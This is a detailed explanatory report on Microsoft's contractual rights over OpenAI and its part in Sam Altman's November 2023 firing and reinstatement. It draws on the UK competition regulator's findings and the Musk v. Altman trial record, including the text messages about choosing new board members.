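# Microsoft's role in the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and its board observer seat

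## What power did Microsoft have over OpenAI before November 2023?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had less than an hour's notice. It offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and by the night of 21 November OpenAI had announced that Altman would return under a largely new board. People have disagreed ever since about whether Microsoft brought about his return, and whether it had come to control OpenAI even though it could not vote for the company's directors.

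Most public knowledge of the contracts comes from a merger inquiry and a lawsuit. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened the inquiry three weeks after the firing. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the terms, though the regulator removed many passages at the companies' request. In the lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and warned that the exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought the claims too late, so the trial put the documents on the record but did not settle how to interpret them.

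### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity. Its certificate of incorporation, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general, states that the corporation has no stock and does not exist "for the private gain of any person". By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing their research needed. In March 2019 they announced a commercial arm, a capped-profit company whose investors could earn only up to a set multiple of their investment, with anything beyond that going to the charity. The charity then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to the background facts in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*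 (available on FindLaw).

Control of OpenAI's capped-profit company was separate from its economic ownership. The charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the capped-profit company, including its strategy, management and daily business. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a holding company that pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and other investors and owned most of the capped-profit company, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

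In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI's investors had bought into its commercial company, but the directors who could dismiss Altman sat on the board of the charity that controlled it. The charity had no shareholders, so investors had no voting rights over OpenAI's management decisions (Fortune, 2025).

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

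Microsoft invested in OpenAI three times before the crisis. The FindLaw text of the court order is the source for the caps on Microsoft's returns, and the CMA is the source for the information on board rights.

| Date | Investment | Ceiling on Microsoft's return | Right to appoint a director of the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Yes, never used |
| March 2021 | up to $2 billion | $12 billion | Yes, never used |
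| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | No |

Neither company disclosed the 2021 investment until January 2023. Together, the caps on Microsoft's return come to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, the figure Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave its board in a January 2023 memo. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the number when he testified in May 2026, GeekWire reported, and added that the return could as easily have been zero. Amy Hood, the finance chief, had never considered the cap much of a restraint. In July 2019 she wrote to colleagues that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", and that if OpenAI succeeded, the main gains would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

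OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft tied the computing capacity for training and running its models to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. From 2019 Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider to both the OpenAI charity and its company, and it undertook to build a supercomputer for them. The 2023 agreements required OpenAI to buy several more supercomputers and to host all its models and services on Azure. Some of Microsoft's cash could therefore return to it as cloud revenue, as Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* within days of the first deal.

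In 2019 Microsoft received the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. The 2021 and 2023 agreements widened this into an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. The companies also shared revenue from commercial use. Microsoft's share was roughly 20%, according to press reports cited in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

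Microsoft's licence had an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the wide range of tasks humans can. If OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models, which were much of what it had paid for.

Nadella knew this left him exposed. He testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". It could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and he called the decision to invest a "one-way door". In April 2022, during preparations for the $10 billion round, he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to IBM and Microsoft's early PC partnership, from which Microsoft emerged as the stronger company.

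### The formal rights

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire read, lists "Major Decisions" that OpenAI could not take without its investors' approval. Among them were merging or dissolving the company, restructuring it and paying money out to the partners. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners (the outside investors) who together had contributed a majority of the limited partners' money. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of that money, which gave it an effective veto.

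The 85% refers to the money that limited partners had put in, on which the veto depended, not to ownership of the whole company. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn in July 2019 that Microsoft held a "significant but not majority" stake. That is probably compatible with the 85%, since a stake in the whole company also depends on what the charity and the employees held. Microsoft's approval right only let it block actions, so it could refuse a merger but could not propose one or direct the managers to do anything.

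Brockman also told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the charity's board and had not taken it up. The 2019 and 2021 agreements both gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director, but Microsoft did not use it, and the 2023 agreements dropped it. From January 2023 Microsoft had no right to appoint anyone to the board of the charity, of OpenAI GP LLC or of the capped-profit company. This history does not fit a common explanation from the week of the firing, given for instance in the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, that Microsoft had no seat because a board guided by a mission did not need to give investors a say.

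The 2023 agreements also limited investors' votes to what the CMA calls typical financial investor protections. The published decision mentions one further Microsoft right, but the regulator withheld its content. Microsoft clearly kept some right to approve structural changes, because Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that it covered OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation. He said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" over the running of OpenAI.

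Microsoft could not veto the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, because a dismissal did not change the company's structure, distribute money, or involve a merger or dissolution. The contracts left management decisions like this one to the charity.

### Influence without a vote

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft conceded the point. Under UK merger law, material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, while de facto control is the practical ability to determine that policy without a majority of votes. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither, but in September 2024 it described several ways Microsoft could influence it.

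The trial record includes some examples of Microsoft's influence. Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that $100 million in revenue was the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022. She testified that Altman had said the target was important for securing continued investment from Microsoft, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation to meet it. In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella to ask when he would like ChatGPT's paid subscription to start, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. According to the CMA, OpenAI also consulted Microsoft in the first half of 2023 about a proposed collaboration with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead.

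Musk tweeted in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes of a Microsoft executives' meeting the next month contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", presumably about OpenAI. But OpenAI still decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue, and in August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA found that Microsoft seemed content to let OpenAI make its own deal with Apple. The evidence suggests that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI's commercial choices but much less control than an owner would. The executives' phrase is better read as a worry about appearances than as a description of Microsoft's legal position.

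In these examples, Nadella and his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, dealt with Altman and his managers, and hardly at all with the independent directors. Altman considered the nonprofit's control real enough to want it gone. In February 2022 he shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI had not carried out the plan by November 2023, so Microsoft's influence still depended largely on Altman, whom the nonprofit's board could dismiss.

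Microsoft's greatest power over OpenAI was its control of compute. Fortune (2023), writing three days after the firing, called the ability to withhold compute Microsoft's "even bigger trump card", and the CMA agreed that this control let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. But a threat to withhold compute could have prevented the firing only if the board expected it or Microsoft learned of the decision in time to make it. Microsoft did not learn in time, so the threat could matter only afterwards. Carrying it out would have damaged Microsoft's $13 billion investment and the products it had built on OpenAI's models.

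### The board and its power to remove

At the start of November 2023 the charity had six directors. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, its president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever joined the three independents against Altman, giving them four of the six votes. That was a majority because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had already left the board. If all three had stayed, a majority would have required five votes.

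The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 made the directors the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors. The certificate of incorporation states that the corporation has no members, but under either document, nobody outside the board had a vote. A majority of the members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice.

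A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman and Brockman, and the board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing. But four directors could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board in writing, without notice. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent the same day.

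The members may have amended the bylaws before 2023, since the 2016 text allowed at most seven directors and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* counted eight in 2019. Still, The Economist relied on the 2016 bylaws for the majority's power to add and remove directors, and described the board as "answerable only to itself". This account fits what happened to Brockman, who chaired the board. He wrote on X that he had not known of the meeting to fire Altman, and his fellow directors removed him from the board the same day.

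A seat on the board would not have given Microsoft a veto. The four directors who removed Sam Altman would still have been a majority of seven, and they could have signed the decision without telling Microsoft's director. A seat might have given Microsoft some sense of the directors' unease in the months before.

The board's statement on 17 November gave one reason: Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner and McCauley later gave examples. Both testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had also kept his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund from the board and given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. On ChatGPT, Altman replied that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that the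 release was a "research preview" of existing technology. After reviewing internal documents from both companies, the CMA concluded that the dismissal was unrelated to the partnership or to any concern about Microsoft.

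## What did Microsoft do between Altman's firing and his return?

### A few minutes' warning

By Thursday 16 November the board had told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. The board did not tell Microsoft, so Murati called Nadella and Scott herself on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired at noon Pacific time, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck."

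The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Press reports at the time said about a minute, and later timelines such as Neuron Makers' *Five Days* repeat that figure. GeekWire's figure is compatible with the CMA's because GeekWire measures the notice Microsoft had before Altman was told, while the CMA measures the notice it had before the public was told. GeekWire reports that OpenAI published its statement immediately after telling Altman, but other accounts put about half an hour between the two. Microsoft therefore had somewhere between 10 and 45 minutes' notice of the public announcement. The one-minute figure is hard to reconcile with Murati's call and is probably a mistake, unless it refers to a later, more official notice.

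Nadella testified in May 2026 that a director should have contacted Microsoft as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", and he called the whole affair "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Brockman resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and several other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Microsoft had depended on a stable team at OpenAI, and by Friday night it could not be sure that team would still exist in a week.

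Publicly, Nadella began by reassuring investors that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's technology, Fortune (2026) reported. He also assured customers that their services would continue. In a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher he went further, saying of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about that remark as a sign of control. Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the AI the two companies had developed. The licence makes this a reasonable reading, but Microsoft still needed the researchers to build new models.

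Microsoft began preparing to employ Altman without its executives knowing why the board had fired him. On Sunday 19 November, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with a timeline and "our best understanding of what was going on". He began his explanation by saying that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, his boss. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email, which Scott also sent to Nadella, Smith and Hood. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, and he suspected "jealousies".

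### The company on paper

At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea."

The idea was probably to set up a new company. That evening Nadella sent Altman a detailed message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence") and could file them as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday morning. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and, Smith wrote, "support Sam in whatever way is needed". He added that Microsoft was ready "if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman replied "kk".

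The American Bazaar, citing Nadella's trial testimony, reported that Microsoft had finished the legal work within 24 hours of the firing. But on Saturday night Microsoft still had not filed the papers for Microsoft RAI Inc., and Smith's "if" indicates that the plan was a fallback. Altman was still negotiating with the board, and Microsoft was helping him.

Accounts differ on how hard Nadella pushed for Altman's return. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, said in a videotaped deposition that Nadella appeared interested in restoring the old leadership. People Matters reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Both could be accurate, since a large investor can make its preference obvious without demanding anything. According to Fortune, Nadella worked with Altman to press the board to reverse its decision.

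Press reports that weekend also described Nadella as a mediator in the talks at OpenAI's headquarters, but the CMA's reading of the internal documents suggests they overstated his role. It found a "very limited number" of direct contacts between Microsoft and the board after the firing, all between one Microsoft executive and one director, whose names it withheld. Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and OpenAI's senior managers, who talked to the board often, so any mediating Nadella did was largely through their side.

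### What the staff would have cost

Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The money was meant to match the employees' pay and their unvested equity, the promised stakes in OpenAI that they would receive only if they stayed. Many of them were wealthy on paper. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing had put that sale at risk.

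The $25 billion estimate was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. It averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees, though the amounts must have differed enormously between senior researchers and recent hires. Microsoft would have spent this money to keep OpenAI's staff together, without acquiring the company's models, contracts or name.

Nadella said in his deposition that "in a world of bad choices", hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he most wanted to avoid a situation where "all these people leave and they go to our competition". At the trial, he said "we wanted to hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI.

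He also worried that recruiters would hire away employees one at a time, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. He had reason to worry, because by Monday Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was openly trying to hire OpenAI's staff.

Nadella also testified that he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". That reason is harder to accept, because an offer of well-paid jobs elsewhere makes it safer for employees to leave and gives the board no control over them. Nadella was testifying for a company accused of helping to subvert a charity, so he had reason to describe the offer as a favour to the board. The fear of losing the team to a rival explains more of what Microsoft did, and Nadella had given that explanation in his deposition, before the trial began.

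### The offer of 19 November

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. By then Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, wanted to rehire both of them. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

At 11:53 that night, Pacific time, Nadella made the fallback plan public, announcing on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Pachocki and other researchers who had resigned would go with them. Microsoft's shares had fallen after Friday's news, and the stock market would reopen in less than seven hours, on Monday morning in New York. Investors now learned that Altman was apparently coming to Microsoft rather than going to a rival.

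Microsoft did not use its approval rights for any of this. It offered people jobs, which any company with enough money can do, and it did not need the OpenAI board's consent.

### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned themselves. About 745 of some 770 employees (97%) eventually signed.

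Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had written the report on Altman's conduct that the other directors relied on, and he now publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that, when asked at the trial why he had changed sides, he said he had feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". After he changed sides, nearly the entire staff opposed the other three directors who had fired Altman.

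The employees specifically threatened to go to Microsoft, although Nadella's announcement the night before had been about Altman, Brockman and a group of colleagues. Microsoft's first public offer to all employees came on Tuesday, when Scott posted on X at 6:31 a.m. Pacific time that any OpenAI employee could join the new lab. The CMA says Microsoft "publicly confirmed" the offer, which suggests that the employees already had some private assurance when they signed the letter. They had organised the letter themselves, together with OpenAI's executives, but Microsoft had made it possible for them to name a destination.

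### Nadella's interviews

Nadella gave television interviews on Monday while the signatures were accumulating. When CNBC (2023) asked whether Altman was going to be a Microsoft employee, he said that he was committed to OpenAI and to Altman, and that Microsoft wanted Altman and Brockman "to have a fantastic home if they're not going to be in OpenAI". He said it was up to OpenAI's board, managers and employees whether the staff stayed or left, and that he was "open to both options".

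Nadella seemed to be speaking mainly to customers. Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, was holding its annual conference the following week, and the interviewer suggested that it would present itself as the stable choice. Nadella insisted that Microsoft could keep developing its products whatever happened. As evidence, he said that Altman had chosen Microsoft once and now "chose Microsoft again", though it was still possible that Altman would be back at OpenAI within days.

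Nadella was firmer about the board, telling CNBC it was "very clear that something has to change around the governance". He told Bloomberg the same day that "surprises are bad" and that it was not good for changes to happen without Microsoft in the loop. When asked whether he wanted a board seat for himself or another Microsoft executive, he said only that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He also said he knew of nothing specific that Altman had done, beyond the breakdown in communications that the board had mentioned.

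The CNBC interviewer suggested to Nadella that Microsoft would gain leverage over OpenAI however the crisis ended, because Altman would either return with more control or join Microsoft. Nadella said he did not think of it as leverage, but then described "all of the dependency OpenAI has on Microsoft" for infrastructure, tools and products, which would itself give Microsoft leverage.

### Was Altman ever a Microsoft employee?

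Microsoft probably never hired Altman, although much of what people wrote at the time and since implies that it did. In its chronology, the CMA writes that Microsoft announced it "had hired" Altman, and elsewhere it refers to Microsoft "temporarily hiring him". Many news reports used similar language.

When asked directly in the Bloomberg interview, Nadella was more careful and avoided saying whether Altman was technically on the staff. "Irrespective to where Sam is, he is working with Microsoft," he said, adding that the same had been true on Friday, when Altman still ran OpenAI. BGR's *Satya Nadella Doesn't Know If Sam Altman Actually Works For Microsoft* concluded from that day's interviews that Altman was not yet an employee.

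The timing also suggests that Altman never took up a job at Microsoft. When Nadella made his announcement late on Sunday, Microsoft's lawyers could not yet have filed the papers for the subsidiary planned for the new lab, because the state office was closed until Monday. Microsoft itself could have employed Altman in the meantime, but there is no sign of a contract or a start date. Altman later testified that he had seriously considered taking a role at Microsoft, according to *Altman Testifies on Musk Lawsuit, Reveals 2023 Ouster and Microsoft Temptation*. That summary is a weak source, since it dates the firing to May 2023, but "considered" is consistent with the other evidence. "Temporarily hiring him" is best read as shorthand for a public offer that Altman appeared to have accepted but never took up.

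### The agreement

Altman texted Nadella and Scott on Tuesday morning that he had a "positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and a deal was taking shape. While he negotiated, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about who should sit on the new board.

OpenAI announced the agreement at 10:03 p.m. Pacific time on 21 November. It was already 22 November on the east coast, so accounts differ on the date of Altman's return. Altman would return as chief executive, Toner and McCauley would resign as directors, and Sutskever would also lose his board seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a board of three with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. The changes took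 effect on 29 November.

None of the three directors worked for Microsoft, but the agreement spared Microsoft the $25 billion, since the staff stayed at OpenAI and the new lab was no longer needed. Altman texted the Microsoft executives to thank them for their "partnership and trust" and said he looked forward to an arrangement "you can really depend on".

Nadella's public response on X focused on the board. He wrote that Microsoft was "encouraged by the changes" and considered them a "first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". He had complained on Monday of being kept out of the loop, and by calling the changes a first step, he made clear that he expected more.

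## How far did Microsoft decide the outcome?

Microsoft could have been essential to Altman's return and still have had little say over the new board, so the two questions need separate answers. Whether it was essential to his return depends mainly on what OpenAI's staff would have done without Microsoft's job offer. The main evidence on how much say it had over the new board is a thread of text messages from 21 November 2023.

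### What the job offer changed

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, Luciano-Adams reported. Few people are better placed to describe how those directors reasoned, though Toner has some reason to blame an outside force because she lost her seat in the settlement.

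A threat by 700 people to resign is usually weak, because each of them needs another job and risks leaving alone. OpenAI's employees also had a lot of equity to lose. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their stakes would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Microsoft was prepared to match what they would give up. Employees who knew or guessed this could sign the letter at little risk, because they would keep their OpenAI equity if the board gave way and Microsoft would probably compensate them if it did not.

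Microsoft could also offer the staff something close to their old work, because it held a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the supercomputers that trained the models. A new company founded by Altman would have had to raise money, find chips and build its models from scratch.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft weakened the board's position. If the directors had kept Emmett Shear as chief executive and hired new researchers, they would still have had to buy all their compute from Microsoft, which would have just hired the previous researchers. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest source of money. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that this financial dependence eased only in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors.

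Microsoft's managers had thought about this dependence before the crisis. The CMA cites an internal document dated 25 August 2023, twelve weeks before the firing, as evidence that control of compute gave Microsoft a way to pressure OpenAI, but it removed the details from the published decision. The CMA's account of the five days in November mentions no threat to withhold compute, though Microsoft hardly needed to make one because the directors knew that it supplied OpenAI's computers.

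Toner's remark about the mission suggests why the offer mattered so much to this board. The directors had fired Altman partly because they doubted that they could oversee him. If the staff followed him to Microsoft, the same people would probably build the same technology in a company where the charity had no authority. Taking Altman back under new directors at least kept the work under a nonprofit board. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, the directors had looked for alternatives, including a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company. But OpenAI would have had much less to bring to a merger once its researchers had left.

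### Pressure from elsewhere

Some of the pressure on the board came before Microsoft's public offer. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so officially. Nadella announced the new lab only late that night. Mollman (2023) reported the same day, in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, that OpenAI's other investors also wanted Altman back.

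Microsoft privately promised Altman its support on Saturday evening, so it was already involved when the directors came close to giving in. But neither they nor most of the staff had yet seen a public offer from the company.

OpenAI's own people did much to bring about Altman's return. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired him, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Staff and executives organised the letter themselves. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back that did not depend on Microsoft, because his firing had put at risk the share sale, which would have let them cash out some of their equity.

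Lightcap's texts make it hard to separate Microsoft's pressure from the staff's. A senior OpenAI executive was helping Microsoft work out what it would cost to take OpenAI's employees, while other executives were helping organise the threat to leave. By Monday the two efforts were effectively one campaign, and Altman was in touch with everyone involved.

The directors also explained themselves badly, because their case against Altman was longer than their single public sentence suggested. Sutskever's report to them described "a consistent pattern of lying". In her deposition, McCauley confirmed a list of incidents that had counted against Altman, including that he had told the board a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that he had failed to disclose that a GPT-4 test had been released in India without review by the joint safety board. She also said he had falsely claimed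 she had said Toner should leave the board.

The board published none of this in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that included resistance to oversight. A pattern is harder to explain in a press release than a single offence, and the directors did not explain it. In *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, Meyer (2023) reported that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said the firing was not over a specific disagreement about safety. Employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not say what he had done.

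Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. She had testified similarly in Musk's case. Toner gave a less flattering account in a deposition, saying that Murati had waited to see how the crisis would turn out without realising that she was the one who would decide it.

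Sutskever had changed sides because he, like Murati, feared that OpenAI would collapse. If they were right, the board had to choose between reinstating Altman and letting the company collapse. But Microsoft had made a collapse more likely by giving OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together.

### Would Altman have returned anyway?

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that Altman, the executives and the staff also played important parts. The regulator had internal documents from both companies, so its account is the best-informed one available. But it reached that view in March 2025, more than a year before the jury heard Toner say how the job offer had affected the directors. Her testimony suggests the offer mattered rather more than "influential actor"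 implies.

Nadella's own evidence suggests that the board would have faced much the same threat without Microsoft's help. If he was right to fear a mass departure to a new company or a competitor, many employees would have left anyway. Several senior researchers had resigned on Friday, before anyone had publicly offered them a job.

But even dozens of resignations are far fewer than the 97% of staff who signed the letter. On Sunday night the directors still felt able to reject Altman and appoint Shear, yet two days later they accepted a deal. Microsoft's announcement and the staff letter came between those decisions, within hours of each other, and the signatories named Microsoft as the place they would go. Nobody can now say how many would have signed a letter that named no employer.

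The offer probably made the board give way sooner, and it may have stopped the directors from waiting to see whether the staff were bluffing. Altman might have returned even without it, because he had the support of the investors and most of the executives, and the board had found no successor whom the staff would accept.

### The texts of 21 November

Musk's lawyers obtained a text thread among Altman, Nadella and Scott, which Smith later joined. The version made public in January 2026 hid the names of candidates who did not get board seats. A version released when Nadella testified in May restored many of those names.

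According to GeekWire's reconstruction of the exchange, Altman said on Tuesday that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Larry Summers, another person and "you three", which presumably included Altman. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were "still up in air". Nadella's use of "still" in his question shows that the two had discussed the board before.

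Altman then asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". The candidate was probably Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported from the restored text that Scott gave her a "strong, strong no". Scott proposed Bing Gordon, a games executive and venture capitalist, but dropped the suggestion when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

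The Microsoft executives also suggested people. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, who both had Netflix connections. Scott had a longer list, mostly of technology executives. He also joked that he could leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, to which Nadella gave a thumbs down.

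By evening Altman had proposed a different board of Bret Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with no seat for himself. Smith disliked the idea, calling Summers "so mercurial" and warning Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". His concern was reasonable, because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman while Taylor was on good terms with him, so Summers could easily have the deciding vote.

Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives would accept it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number to call him that night. OpenAI announced the three-man board a few hours later.

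### Who chose the new directors?

Microsoft did not pick any of the new board's three initial members. D'Angelo was already a director. Fortune's sources had named Taylor as a member of the new board on 19 November, two days before the text thread. Altman described Summers as confirmed before the vetting began, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. GeekWire names eleven outsiders whom Microsoft's executives suggested, and only Desmond-Hellmann became a director, in March 2024. Nadella's recommendation may have helped her, but the texts cannot show why the board chose her four months later.

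The final deal was also worse for Altman than the plan he had discussed with Nadella. He lost his board seat, accepted Summers and agreed to an investigation. If Microsoft and Altman had been able to dictate terms, they would hardly have let one of the directors who had fired him stay on. The outgoing board evidently still had some bargaining power, which it used to influence who sat on the new board.

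The outgoing board also had the legal power to appoint the new one. Taylor testified that it formally did so, and Toner agreed that the directors had a say in who joined. Neither fact shows how free they felt to refuse when nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

The evidence that Microsoft vetoed a board candidate is stronger than the evidence that it chose one. Altman asked for Microsoft's approval of Greene, Nadella answered "No", and she did not join the board. GeekWire called the exchange "something closer to a shadow veto". But most of the people Microsoft liked did not join either, so Greene's absence does not prove that Nadella's objection kept her out. The texts do not show whether Altman passed the objection on to the directors, or whether they had wanted her.

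Nadella objected to candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, although they had already left the posts in question. OpenAI's old board had a different rule on conflicts of interest. According to Toner's deposition, which Heath quotes, it excluded people closely involved with companies training advanced language models that would compete with OpenAI's. Nadella's colleagues were not worried about ties to Microsoft itself. Scott's list included Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Scott mentioned Kilgore's time on LinkedIn's board in her favour.

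Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. He replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. The board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", he said, and he had mostly proposed general business leaders. That was a reasonable priority for an investor whose products depended on OpenAI, but it was narrower than the charity's goal of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefited humanity.

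The new directors had less experience of AI safety than the old ones, and Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that this had worried her. But Altman had been pushing in the same direction for months before the firing. The old board had considered several safety researchers for seats, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said Altman had dragged his feet and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. He had also proposed Taylor. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, and recalled that Taylor himself might have raised their long acquaintance as a concern. Altman's preferences therefore explain much of the new board's character, even without Microsoft's influence.

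### Rival readings

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one "to personally vet and approve" the charity's new directors. Toberoff said a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". The texts support the claim that Nadella vetted the directors, but not that Microsoft chose them. Even "approve" is a stretch for Summers, whom Smith opposed and Altman accepted for lack of a better option.

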